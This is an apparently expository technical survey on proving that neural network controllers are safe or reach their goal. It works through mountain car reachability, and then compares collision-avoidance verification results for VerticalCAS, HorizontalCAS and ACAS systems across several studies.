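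A car at rest near p = 0.4, on the upper part of the right-hand hill, speeds up slowly even when the engine pushes right. Gravity subtracts 0.0025 cos(1.2), or about 0.0009, from the engine's push, so the velocity rises by only about 0.0006 per step. One cell covers positions from 0.40 to 0.41 and velocities from 0 to 0.001. A car at rest at 0.405 has a velocity of 0.00063 one step later and has not moved, so it is still in that cell. The graph therefore contains a path that stays in the cell forever. In reality, the velocity is above 0.001 after two steps, and a car that starts at rest at 0.4 and keeps pushing right reaches the goal in 24 steps.

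Halving the cell's height leaves neither half with a self-loop, because the velocity changes by at least 0.00059, which is more than the new height of 0.0005. Making the cell narrower does not help, because a car at rest stays at the same position for one step.

Longer cycles can remain after all self-loops are gone. For example, near the bottom of the valley, where gravity is negligible, one cell might have velocities from 0 to 0.0005 and another the same positions but velocities from −0.0015 to −0.001. Pushing left takes the first range of velocities exactly onto the second, and pushing right takes the second back onto the first. If the cells are 0.01 wide, many of the cars also stay within the same range of positions. Neither cell has a self-loop, but the two form a cycle if "left" is in the first cell's action set and "right" is in the second's. A controller that always brakes would really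 behave like this and keep the car at the bottom. With a better controller, the cycle can still appear if a decision boundary crosses both cells, because the relaxation pairs every action with every state.

### The grid of 2019

Julian and Kochenderfer built their grid by repeatedly splitting every cell that appeared among its own successors, until no cell did. Most of the finished grid is uniform, and the two conditions explain where it is finer.

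The cells are smaller at low speeds. On a track 1.8 long, a car with a velocity of 0.001 changes position enough to leave a cell in one step only if the cell is less than 0.001 wide. Cells that contain zero velocity cannot meet this condition at any width, so the range of velocities they cover must be smaller than the velocity change in one step.

The second area is around p = −0.45. Julian and Kochenderfer explain that gravity is small there because the area is at the bottom of the hill. The exact bottom is at −0.52, where only the engine changes the velocity, by 0.0015 per step. At −0.45 gravity already opposes a push to the right, reducing the change to about 0.00095. A car pushing right at p = −0.9 gains almost 0.0038 per step, so cells at rest there can be about four times as high.

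The third area is around p = 0.4, where the engine is only slightly stronger than gravity, as in the worked cell. Julian and Kochenderfer write that without the finer cells, the analysis would show the car stuck on the side of the hill.

### Places where the car can stand still

Splitting cells removes a self-loop only if every car really leaves. Under a constant command, the car can stand still wherever the engine exactly balances gravity, which requires v = 0 and

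0.0015u = 0.0025 cos(3p)

On this track, the equation has five solutions:

| Command | cos(3p) | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Right (u = 1) | 0.6 | −0.309 and 0.309 |
| Coast (u = 0) | 0 | −0.524 and 0.524 |
| Left (u = −1) | −0.6 | −0.738 |

These states are equilibria, meaning the next state is the same as the current one. If the network pushes right when the car is at rest at p = 0.309, any cell that contains this state also contains its successor. The cell therefore has a self-loop however small it is, and the proof fails at every resolution. This failure is correct, because a car that starts in this state never reaches the goal.

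No real car starts at exactly an equilibrium, and at 0.309 and 0.524 any nudge would free it. Close to 0.309, for example, the distance from the equilibrium grows by up to about 8% per step, and rounding errors would free a simulated car after roughly 500 steps. But a car that starts closer takes longer to get away, so no time bound holds for all starts. At the other three equilibria, a displaced car is pulled back, so it can stay nearby for a long time if the network outputs the same command throughout the neighborhood.

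Equilibria also make the analysis harder at nearby positions. If a car is at rest a small distance x to the right of 0.309, pushing right changes its velocity by only about 0.006x per step. At x = 0.01 that is 0.00006, so the cells have to be about a tenth as tall as at p = 0.4. A controller that backs off for another run-up from there is therefore easier to verify, and often faster too. From rest at p = 0.31, pushing right all the way would take about 80 steps.

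A disturbance turns each equilibrium into a band of positions, because the error in the command can supply the remaining force needed to keep the car still. With w = 0.25 and a push to the right, the car can stand still at any position from 0.241 to 0.368.

True obstacles include more than equilibria. A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with a jump allowed after each step, no matter how small the jumps must be. *Rigorous numerical models for the dynamics of complex Henon mappings* relates the strongly connected components of a graph of boxes to states that are mutually reachable with such jumps. A grid in effect allows jumps of about a cell width, so refining it removes cycles that need large jumps. Cycles that can be closed with arbitrarily small jumps survive every refinement, including equilibria and periodic runs, which need no jumps.

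### The result for all starts

Julian and Kochenderfer started with all cells and no disturbance. The reachable set shrank until it contained only states with p = 0.6, which proves that the car reaches the goal from every position and velocity in the model's range. The proof also succeeds with engine errors of up to w = 0.25.

Since no self-loop remained, the network cannot push right when the car is at rest at −0.309 or 0.309, coast when it is at rest at −0.524 or 0.524, or push left when it is at rest at −0.738. A tester could check these five states before building any grid, and a wrong command at any of them would mean that no proof for all starts is possible.

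### The edges of the track and the goal

A proof of arrival is especially vulnerable to lost states because the set of states is supposed to shrink, whereas unexpected shrinking in a proof of safety may look suspicious. If a program cuts off next-state regions at the left end of the track, it drops the cars that hit the end, and the set may shrink to the goal even though some of those cars never arrive. Checking that every cell has at least one successor, which *Morse Graphs* explicitly assumes, catches some of these errors. The check misses cases where a region loses one part and keeps another, because the cell still has a successor.

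Julian and Kochenderfer do not describe their rule for the edges, and the rule affects the arrival times. If the model holds the car at p = −1.2 but leaves its velocity unchanged, a car that arrives there at a velocity of −0.07 stays until its velocity turns positive. Gravity adds 0.0022 to the velocity per step, so this takes 19 steps if the network pushes right and 95 if it pushes left. The Farama Foundation's version sets the velocity to zero at the edge, and the car leaves almost immediately. The car leaves under either rule because gravity there is stronger than the engine.

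The goal also needs separate treatment, because p = 0.6 is a line and no ordinary cell lies inside it. One solution is to add a single goal cell to the graph. If a next-state region extends to p' ≥ 0.6, it gets an arrow to the goal cell, and only the part short of 0.6 gets arrows to ordinary cells. Otherwise, a car exactly at 0.6 would also count as being in the last ordinary cell, and the analysis could include paths where it rolls back down the hill.

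Redirecting the arrows at the goal is harmless when proving that the car arrives at some time, but such a proof doesn't show that the car stays. At p = 0.6 the car is past the crest, so gravity adds 0.0006 to its velocity at every step. A car held at the edge will stay there if it keeps pushing right or coasts. If the network pushes left, the velocity falls by 0.0009 per step and the car eventually comes back.

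To prove that a system stays at or near the goal, the analyst needs a set that no run leaves, and a short calculation can verify one. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) trained a network to steer a simple vehicle to a goal, rewarding it for reachable sets that stopped moving. The computed set for step 23 lay inside the set for step 22, so a vehicle that enters the step 22 set never leaves it. That set was about 5.5 units long, while the goal was a square with sides of 1, so the calculation proves that the vehicle stays in the area around the goal, but not that it stays in the goal itself.

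### When the dynamics differ

The order in which the model updates position and velocity has a large effect on the car's swings. In Julian and Kochenderfer's model, the new position depends on the old velocity. For small swings around the bottom of the valley with the engine off, each step enlarges areas in the state space by 0.75%, so the swings grow by about 31% over a full swing of about 73 steps. In the Farama Foundation's version, the new position depends on the new velocity, and small swings neither grow nor shrink. The first model therefore makes it easier for the car to climb the hill. The disturbance acts only on the velocity, so a proof for the first model that allows a bounded disturbance does not automatically cover the second.

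This matters for the test by Sinha and colleagues, who ran the verified network of Ivanov and colleagues from slightly different starts and found rare failures. They drew the initial velocity from a normal distribution with variance 10^−4, so it was typically about 0.01 in size, a seventh of the top speed. The equations in their appendix also use the new velocity to update the position, whereas the proof used the old one, so strictly speaking the proof did not cover even the cars that started at rest. They describe the set of failing starts as extremely irregular in shape, which would also make it hard to separate from the successful starts using rectangular cells.

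A run failed this test if its reward was 90 or less. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal minus 0.1u² for every step, so a slow or wasteful run can reach the goal and still fail. The failure rate therefore doesn't show how often the car fails to get up the hill.

### A proof from part of the valley

Ivanov and colleagues proved arrival by carrying sets of states forward from small groups of starts. Their network has two hidden layers of 16 units with the sigmoid activation function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), and outputs any command between −1 and 1. Their tool, Verisig, turns this network into differential equations. For a fixed input x, let g(t) = σ(tx). Then

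g(0) = 1/2

dg/dt = x g(1 − g)

and at t = 1 the value is σ(x). Evaluating a unit is thus the same as following a differential equation for one unit of artificial time. Each layer becomes a stage with its own equations. Flow*, a program for bounding physical motion with Taylor models, can then analyze the network and the car together.

Ivanov and colleagues had to divide the resting starts, from −0.6 to −0.4, into 13 intervals because the network gives very different commands from different starts, which makes the bounds loose. They proved that the car reaches the goal from 12 of the intervals, covering starts from −0.59 upward. Each proof took 8 to 24 minutes, about three hours in total. The car arrives within 100 steps from starts above −0.57 and within 112 from the other proved starts. The intervals at both ends took longest because the car can hit the left end of the track from there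 but doesn't always, and the analysis has to follow both cases.

For ten of the intervals, the reward follows from the arrival time. Each step reduces the reward by at most 0.1, so a car that arrives within 100 steps earns at least 90 whatever commands it uses. The start at −0.6 shows the difference between the two properties, because the car reached the goal but earned only 88. Losing about 12 points takes around 120 steps, even at full power throughout.

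Julian and Kochenderfer's proof covers many more starts, but Ivanov and colleagues' proof handles a continuous command. The two proofs concern different networks, so they do not show which method would do better on the same network.

### Working backward from the goal

Another approach works backward from the goal to find states that are certain to reach it. With disturbances, the same state can lead to different runs, so Akinwande and colleagues distinguish states that may reach the goal, meaning at least one possible run does, from states that must reach it, meaning all possible runs do. A proof of arrival needs the "must" set. Any approximation of that set has to lie inside it, because including even one state that doesn't belong could make the proof false.

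The rounds that compute the ranks produce such a set. A cell gets a rank only when all its successors have one, so a spurious arrow can only keep a cell out of the set. Akinwande and colleagues search for boxes instead of using a grid. For each step backward, they compute a box that contains every state that may reach the target, then look inside it for a smaller box from which the system is certain to reach the target. One method shrinks the outer box toward its center. Another tests sample points and fits a box between the ones that succeed. A forward analysis must then confirm that every state in the candidate box leads into the target.

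Their FABRIC method combines a few backward steps with a longer forward analysis. If the forward set lies inside the "must" set when the two meet, every start reaches the goal. They compared the time for this with the time for a forward analysis alone, here for the largest networks:

| Problem | State variables | Forward only | FABRIC, proof of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart (TORA) | 4 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s |
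| Car (Unicycle) | 4 | 2,928 s | 385 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s |

Combining forward and backward analysis helps when the forward sets become slow to compute and a few quick backward steps can replace the last forward ones. For the car, three backward steps replaced the last three of 50 and made the proof more than seven times faster. On the cart, the backward analysis took more time than it saved. On the aircraft problem, the repeated checks of candidate boxes took more time than the combination saved. A forward analysis also proves arrival and avoidance in one run, while FABRIC needs a separate backward run for each. With both runs counted, FABRIC was still two to three times faster than forward analysis on the car, but took up to twice as long on the aircraft.

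The method requires the trajectories from all starts to be in the goal at the same step. This suits a small set of starts whose trajectories move together. In the mountain car problem, one start may be a single step from the goal while another may need several swings, so the model would first have to be changed to hold cars at the goal once they arrive.

### Lyapunov functions

The ranks are a simple kind of Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that decreases along every run. *Combinatorial vs. classical dynamics* (2021) constructs such a function for another sort of cell model and proves that it decreases along every solution in the part of the model considered. Its values are whole numbers, like the ranks. A whole number that decreases at every step decreases by at least one each time, so the time bound follows immediately. With a continuous function V, the analyst also has to show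 that V decreases by at least some fixed amount ε at every step outside the goal. A run that starts at s then reaches the goal within V(s)/ε steps.

The mountain car shows why a suitable function can be hard to find. Its energy is

E = v²/2 + (0.0025/3) sin(3p)

where the second term comes from height. If the engine pushes in the direction of motion, it adds about 0.0015 times the speed to E at each step, so −E is a natural candidate. But the gain disappears whenever the car turns round, since its speed is then zero, so the decrease has no fixed minimum. And each time the network pushes against the motion, the engine takes energy away. The function would have to account for the phase of the swing and for where the network changes its command. The ranks do this automatically, at the price of storing a number for every cell.

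A continuous function needs no grid, which makes it attractive for systems with many variables. Akinwande and colleagues mention several concepts related to the Lyapunov function, including barrier certificates, which separate the reachable states from the dangerous ones.

### A mountain car with a camera

In the proofs so far, the controller knows the car's exact position. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) used a second network to estimate the position from an image, and passed that estimate to a verified mountain car network. The verified network still received the exact velocity, because a single image doesn't show it. They blurred the images to imitate a degraded camera, and the estimation errors varied greatly along the track.

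Bounding the second network's error for all possible images is not feasible, so they measured it in simulation. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps from rest, with starts between −0.55 and −0.45, and used 1,500 of them to set the bounds. They divided the track into seven regions and recorded each run's largest error in each region. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a bound for a new run. If the new run comes from the same random source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among theirs. The seven regions share a total failure probability of 5% equally, so the bound for each region is the tenth-largest of its 1,500 recorded errors.

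Verisig then computes reachable sets as if these bounds always held. A random run has at least a 95% probability of staying inside the sets for all 90 steps.

Using a separate bound for each region makes the sets much narrower. In an earlier version of the work, *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), a single bound for the whole track led to a set 0.94 wide at its widest, more than half the track. With seven well-chosen regions, the widest set was 0.115. The computation is slow because a set that overlaps several regions has to be followed separately for each. Geng and colleagues needed 256 hours to compute their tightest sets, compared with about 48 hours for a method whose bounds depend on time instead of position. The total width of their sets over all steps was 21% smaller than that method's best result.

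The 95% guarantee is for runs with random starts and random image errors, not for each start separately. It could hold even if the car always left the computed sets when it started in one short stretch of positions, as long as random starts rarely fell there. The cell method rules out this kind of failure, but only for a controller that receives the true state.

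## Proving that a collision is never reached

A collision-avoidance controller is safe if no path in the transition graph leads from a starting cell to a dangerous one. The graph can contain cycles, even though a cycle outside the goal would block the proof that every mountain car arrives. For example, two aircraft that cruise safely for an hour with 1,000 feet of altitude between them keep returning to the same cells.

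### From one step to all time

Following the paths for a fixed number of steps proves safety only for that long. To prove it for all time, the analyst needs a set of cells, I, that meets three conditions:

- I contains every starting cell.
- Every successor of a cell in I is also in I.
- I contains no dangerous cell.

Computer scientists call such a set an inductive invariant. The first condition ensures that the state is in I at time 0. The second ensures that if the state is in I at time t, it is also in I at time t + 1, so by induction it never leaves I. The third ensures that no state in I is dangerous. The computer checks a single step from each cell, and the induction extends the result to unlimited time.

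To find an invariant, a program can begin with the starting cells and keep adding successors until a round adds nothing new. The resulting set is called a fixed point. The process has to stop because the number of cells is finite, and the proof succeeds if the final set contains no dangerous cell.

For example, let the cells be 100-foot bands of altitude difference. The 0–100 band is dangerous, and every start is at 400 feet or more. At each step, the controller increases the difference by 10 to 20 feet if it is below 400 feet, while above 400 feet the difference can drift by up to 30 feet either way. The band 400–500 leads to 370–530, so the program adds the band 300–400. That band leads to 310–420, which touches only bands already in the set. All bands from 300 feet up therefore form an invariant. The graph has a cycle between 300–400 and 400–500, which only means the difference may hover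 around 400 feet forever.

In their paper on aircraft collision avoidance, Julian and Kochenderfer instead keep the separate sets C(t), which show how the smallest possible separation changes during an encounter, and stop when two successive sets are equal. If the sets fall into a repeating cycle, this also proves safety for all time, provided no set up to the first repetition contains a dangerous cell. In all their collision avoidance experiments, the sets stopped changing.

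### VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

Large passenger aircraft must carry TCAS, a collision avoidance system that chooses its advice by hand-written rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up scores in an optimized table (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The version for large crewed aircraft, ACAS Xa, tells the pilot to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. Some of these systems were not public in 2019, so Julian and Kochenderfer wrote VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS as open research systems, modelled on early prototypes of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu.

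For both VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, the danger is a near midair collision, in which the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Each system controls one of these separations and represents the other by a countdown, τ. In VerticalCAS, τ is the number of seconds until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. A state is dangerous only if τ is 0 and the altitude difference is below 100 feet, so an intruder at the same altitude is harmless while τ is 20. In HorizontalCAS, τ is the number of seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

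The countdown τ stays at zero once it gets there. The intruder might be flying in the same direction at the same speed, so the aircraft may have to stay apart vertically indefinitely. A proof that stops at τ = 0 would not cover that case.

VerticalCAS gives one of nine advisories each second. After each one, the model pilot accelerates until the aircraft complies and then holds that climb rate. The table below shows the assumed accelerations in feet per second squared, first in the model that produced the scores and then in the proof. The number δ is the extra freedom the proof allows the pilot.

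| Advisory | Score model | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −10.7 to 10.7 | −3 − δ to 3 + δ |
| Do not climb, or descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | about −16.2 to −8.3 | −12.2 ± δ |
| Do not descend, or climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | about 8.3 to 16.2 | 12.2 ± δ |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min | −16.2 to −10.7 | −13.4 ± δ |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or 2,500 ft/min | 10.7 to 16.2 | 13.4 ± δ |

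HorizontalCAS has five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. In the proof, a weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.5, each with an allowance δ.

The scores depend on the previous advisory, which makes the system less likely to switch advisories too often. VerticalCAS has a separate network for each of the nine previous advisories. The transition graph therefore needs nine copies of every cell, and an arrow for "climb" leads to the copies for the "climb" network. HorizontalCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and eight values of τ. The system rounds other values of τ down to the nearest of these eight.

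### What Julian and Kochenderfer proved about VerticalCAS

The proof must assume tighter limits on the pilot's behavior than the score model does. The scores balance the probability of a collision against a penalty for alerts, so the best policy may leave a very small risk of collision. A reachability analysis counts every possible collision, however improbable.

The analysis begins with every cell at τ = 40 seconds. At each step it also adds the cells at the top and bottom of the altitude range, 3,000 feet above and below, because an intruder could appear there with less than 40 seconds left. The intruder flies level throughout. The smallest separations that Julian and Kochenderfer could prove are:

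| δ (ft/s²) | At τ = 0 | After the set settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 ft | 530 ft |
| 1 | 375 ft | 530 ft |
| 2 | 215 ft | 510 ft |
| 3 | 200 ft | 510 ft |
| 4 | 113 ft | 420 ft |
| 5 | 101 ft | 420 ft |
| 6 | 12 ft | no proof |

With δ = 0, the sets settle 29 seconds after the countdown reaches zero. The closest approach comes at the start of those 29 seconds, and the networks then widen the gap. The proof holds up to δ = 5 and fails at δ = 6, though the 12 feet may come from over-approximation.

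An allowance of δ = 4 is enough for the proof to cover every acceleration in the score model after an order to climb or descend. After "clear of conflict", however, the score model includes accelerations of up to 10.7 in either direction, while the proof with δ = 5 covers only those up to 8. The proof therefore does not cover a pilot who has received no order and pushes the nose down hard.

The result for δ = 5 also depends on checking only whole seconds. Between two checks, the altitude difference can dip below a straight line by up to an eighth of the acceleration, here about 2.3 feet, which is enough to take it from 101 feet to below 100. The margin is large enough with δ = 4, so a strict guarantee for every moment extends only to that value.

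An earlier version of the proof, in the paper that introduced the method, used smaller networks and ended at τ = 0. In that version, Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot accelerate at between g/4 and g/3 (8.05 to 10.7 feet per second squared) after an ordinary order. They could no longer prove safety when the pilot could accelerate at up to g/2. The December 2019 work added the fixed point, which made the guarantee hold for unlimited time.

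All these limits are hard bounds rather than probabilistic ones. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) is instead aimed at probabilistic guarantees for networks based on VerticalCAS.

### HorizontalCAS and the fast intruder

For HorizontalCAS, the analysis starts 80 seconds before the loss of vertical separation, with the intruder anywhere in sensor range. At each step, it adds the cells at the edge of that range to the reachable set. With δ = 0, it proves a separation of at least 1,046 feet, and the reachable sets stop changing 115 seconds after τ reaches zero.

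The proved separation is also more than the 692.5 feet needed to rule out a near midair collision between the one-second checks.

The assumptions about turning are much stricter than those about climbing. With δ = 0, the intruder flies straight and the own aircraft turns at exactly the assumed rate. Increasing δ slightly reduced the margin and then made a near midair collision reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore lowered the penalty for alerts in the score model and trained new networks. These networks alert more often, and the proof succeeds for them with δ = 0.2 degrees per second. The original score model let the intruder turn at up to 1 degree per second, so the proof covers only a fifth of that range.

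The intruder also has to be slower than the own aircraft, by 15 feet per second in the main proof. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety with equal speeds, because the over-approximation included positions closer than the intruder could actually get. They conclude that the method cannot guarantee safety when the intruder has at least as much control authority as the own aircraft, since the intruder could then chase the own aircraft into a collision.

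The grid makes this worse. If the intruder follows directly behind at the same speed, the true distance never changes, but rounding outward can bring the intruder one cell closer at each step until the graph contains a path to a collision. If the intruder instead falls back by 15 feet every second, the growing distance can offset small rounding errors.

Rounding also lets an intruder in the graph curve toward the own aircraft, even though the intruder's course is fixed in the model. The heading cells are one degree wide, so after a turn of 1.5 degrees the new headings straddle two cells. The analysis keeps both cells, which adds half a degree on each side, and the rounding repeats every second.

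Julian and Kochenderfer also tested how late the system may start to react. A system that has to avoid several aircraft might ignore one of them for a while. They removed all starting positions inside a circle given by

(x − 200t)² + y² = (200t + 2,000)²

where x is the distance ahead in feet, y the distance to the side, and t a time in seconds. For t = 20 the circle reaches 10,000 feet ahead, and the analysis could not prove safety. For t = 24 it reaches 11,600 feet ahead, and the proof succeeded. Both circles reach 2,000 feet behind the aircraft. The networks' decisions about intruders beyond the larger circle therefore don't matter for safety, and an analyst could use coarser cells there.

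### Pilots who react late

The analysis so far assumes that the pilot obeys each advisory immediately. TCAS assumes a delay of five seconds, and the score model of ACAS X treats the delay as random. Julian and Kochenderfer tested VerticalCAS with a delay of up to three seconds. Their analysis stores the last three advisories that led to each cell and lets the pilot follow any of them.

Many near midair collisions then became reachable, even with δ = 0. Suppose the intruder is slightly above, and the system orders a descent. The pilot is still following an older order to climb and ends up above the intruder. The sensible advice is now to keep climbing, so the system reverses its order. But the pilot is now acting on the earlier order to descend and goes back down. The aircraft can keep crossing the intruder's altitude until the countdown runs out.

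A rule outside the network fixes this. ACAS X already adds "online costs" to its scores during flight, for example to discourage descents close to the ground. Julian and Kochenderfer used such a cost to forbid a second reversal. Their analysis counts reversals and keeps the previous advisory wherever the system would reverse a second time. With this rule, no near midair collision was reachable at τ = 0. The proof covers the network and the rule together, so it applies only if the aircraft uses both.

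The model pilot behaves more erratically than most real pilots would. A pilot with a steady three-second delay carries out orders late but in sequence. The analysis also allows the pilot to follow a new order during one second and an older one during the next. The analysis is therefore sound for any mixture of delays up to three seconds, but it may produce failures that no steady delay could cause.

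### Position errors of 5%

For HorizontalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the measured position could be off by up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, or 500 feet at a range of 10,000 feet. When they enlarged the verifier's queries to cover this error, the proof failed. In many cells, both "strong left" and "strong right" became possible after every previous advisory, so the graph contained paths on which the system repeatedly reverses its advisory until the aircraft collide.

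They suggest the same kind of remedy as for the late pilot, either a higher penalty on reversals in training or an online cost, but they did not report a proof with either. The analysis may also be too pessimistic here, since it allows the error to jump from one extreme to the other every second. Katz, Moss and colleagues note that errors in estimating an intruder's bearing are correlated over time, so a real sensor's error would more often stay in the same direction.

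### ACAS sXu, a system for small drones

In *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020), Irfan, Julian and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on an early prototype of ACAS sXu, the version for small unmanned aircraft. They analyzed its turn advisories for one pair of speeds, 186 feet per second for the own aircraft and 142 for the intruder.

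A first attempt with a coarse grid was inconclusive. A second, with about five times as many cells, proved a guaranteed separation of 1,000 feet. The networks had not changed, so the first attempt failed only because of over-approximation.

Irfan and colleagues also analyzed the table from which the networks had learned:

| δ (degrees per second) | Network | Table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 ft | 781 ft |
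| 0.1 | 819 ft | 410 ft |
| 0.2 | 475 ft | 280 ft |

With δ = 0.1, the network meets the 500-foot limit and the table does not. Irfan and colleagues take this as a sign that replacing the table with networks does not degrade safety. The figures are lower bounds, though, so the table's real separation may be greater than 410 feet. The table gives every state the advisory of the nearest grid point, which makes its decision boundaries jagged. This may put more cells on a boundary and loosen the analysis.

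The results depended heavily on where the intruder started. When every intruder began at the edge of sensor range and already at the same altitude, the networks kept at least 820 feet of separation even with δ = 0.5. Intruders that start above or below are more difficult because they can be horizontally close when the countdown begins.

The table's strong advisories stand for turns of 3 degrees per second, but the proof assumes turns of 3.5 ± δ degrees per second. Only the results with δ = 0.5 include a drone that turns at 3 degrees per second, and those results cover only intruders that start at the same altitude.

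The study also shows that a network's local behavior is a poor guide to safety. Irfan and colleagues checked whether the networks gave the table's advisory throughout regions where neighboring grid points agree. On average, the networks did so in 97.7% of the sampled volume, but one did so in only 67%. The closed loop was still safe, because a wrong advisory in one second need not lead to a collision if later ones are good.

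### ACAS Xu between the seconds

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, criticize an earlier analysis of ACAS Xu for checking the aircraft only at separate instants. Their method carries boxes forward from small sets of starting states and bounds the motion over each whole second. It also accounts for the controller's computing time by applying each command one second after the measurement it is based on.

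They analyzed 45 networks made for an ACAS Xu prototype. The intruder enters a circle with a radius of 8,000 feet and flies straight at 600 feet per second, while the own aircraft flies at 700. The encounter ends when the intruder leaves the circle, so the analysis doesn't need a fixed point. They proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states, though the share fell to about 75% around some positions ahead and to the side. They suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller whenever an encounter begins in a state not proved safe. Some of the remaining 9.7% may have been unsafe, since Bak and Tran later found collisions with networks of this kind.

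### VerSAILLE: an invariant proved in advance

The cell method computes a new invariant for every controller, whereas *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) starts from an invariant already proved. Its method, VerSAILLE, uses a control envelope, a rule for which commands are allowed in each state. A proof in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that mix computation and continuous motion, shows that any controller that obeys the envelope is safe forever.

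Their simplest example is a car approaching a slower one. Let p be the gap, v the speed at which the gap closes and B the strongest braking. The car needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing in, so the invariant is p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B). The envelope allows any acceleration that is certain to preserve this invariant until the next decision.

Checking a network then only requires determining whether there is a state inside the invariant where the network gives a command that the envelope forbids. If there is none, the induction from the start of this section applies, with the formula in place of the set of cells. The guarantee needs no grid and covers every moment, including those between decisions.

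The formula contains v², but most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues enclose the curves between straight pieces and pass the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier. The straight pieces can produce false counterexamples, so a second program checks each counterexample against the exact formula.

One of their cruise-control networks gave forbidden commands for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these commands led to crashes. After they trained it further, often starting from those inputs, they could prove it safe except at very small gaps. Another network steered an airship through random gusts for 30,000 steps without a crash. The analysis still found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of its input space, but these commands cause trouble only after rare sequences of gusts.

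### The vertical networks, safe and unsafe

Teuber and colleagues also analyzed vertical collision avoidance networks from the same line of work as VerticalCAS, again with an intruder in level flight. Their verdict seems to contradict that of Julian and Kochenderfer:

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none |
| Do not descend | safe | none |
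| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 |

Each counterexample region lies within one linear region of the network and contains a state where the network gives a forbidden advisory. Counterexample regions can be tiny, so their number doesn't show how often a pilot would encounter one. But Teuber and colleagues give an example collision for each of the six unsafe cases. In one, the network switches its advisory from climb to descend, and a near midair collision follows six seconds later.

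The two analyses differ in almost every assumption:

| | Julian and Kochenderfer, December 2019 | Teuber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 5 layers of 25 units | 6 layers of 45 units |
| Starts | all cells at τ = 40, plus intruders that appear 3,000 ft above or below | any state in the invariant with τ from 6 to 40 |
| Altitude difference | up to 3,000 ft | up to 8,000 ft |
| Own climb or descent | up to 2,500 ft/min | up to 6,000 ft/min |
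| Acceleration after an order | 12.2 ± δ or 13.4 ± δ ft/s² | at least 8.05 or 10.7 ft/s² |
| Climb rate after complying | stays constant | any rate that complies |
| "Clear of conflict" | included, with limited acceleration | ignored |
| Time | whole seconds | every moment |

The first line alone rules out a logical contradiction, because the two teams studied different networks, and one set can be safe while the other is unsafe. The other differences matter for the harder question of whether the larger networks would also fail under the 2019 assumptions.

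The choice of starting states probably matters most. In Julian and Kochenderfer's analysis, the networks control the aircraft from the beginning of the countdown, so by the last few seconds they have already steered it away from the intruder. Teuber and colleagues consider every state from which the aircraft can still avoid a collision, including one with six seconds left and the aircraft almost level with the intruder. An aircraft that a network has controlled for half a minute may never reach such a state.

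Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) had already met this problem in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, which examined networks with the same six layers of 45 units. They tested whether a network ever gives an advisory that can no longer lead to safety while another advisory still can. Reluplex found 3,957 counterexamples in 42,032 queries. Many lay where the region that requires a climb meets the region that requires a descent at a single point. The network would have to switch its advice exactly at that point. No network trained to approximate a table will do that, so Julian and colleagues call the test too strict. The envelope of Teuber and colleagues is probably hard to satisfy in the same places.

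Another difference that could produce extra failures is the pilot's freedom after complying. Say the aircraft is level, the intruder is 450 feet above, ten seconds remain, and the order is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A pilot who settles at exactly 1,500 passes about 226 feet below the intruder. One who climbs at 3,000 also obeys the order but comes within about 52 feet. The first model rules out this second pilot, so it can count the advisory as safe, but the envelope allows for that pilot and so has to forbid the advisory.

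The wider range of climb rates also adds hard cases. An aircraft with a climb rate of 6,000 feet per minute needs more than 12 seconds to level off at an acceleration of g/4. Such states lie outside the 2019 grid.

The lower limits on acceleration, by contrast, can't explain the disagreement. With δ = 5, Julian and Kochenderfer allow the pilot to accelerate at as little as 7.2 feet per second squared, less than the 8.05 that Teuber and colleagues require.

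But leaving out "clear of conflict" also makes the test easier to pass. Julian and colleagues found that about two thirds of their counterexamples involved this advisory. One reason is that the optimized table tends to give no order when a collision is imminent and unavoidable. To avoid this, they reuse the advice for τ = 6 whenever τ is lower. The advisory can also be a mistake. In one of their examples, the network gives it close to an intruder although an order could still help.

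The two "safe" verdicts therefore cover less than they appear to. They leave out the advisory that caused most of the trouble in the earlier test, and each applies to only one network. After "do not climb", the system may order a climb. A second later, the network for that previous advisory takes over, and it has 34,658 counterexample regions. Safety for a whole encounter would require every network that can take over to stay within the envelope. Teuber and colleagues searched some cases with a climbing or descending intruder and found collisions even after "do not climb" and "do not descend".

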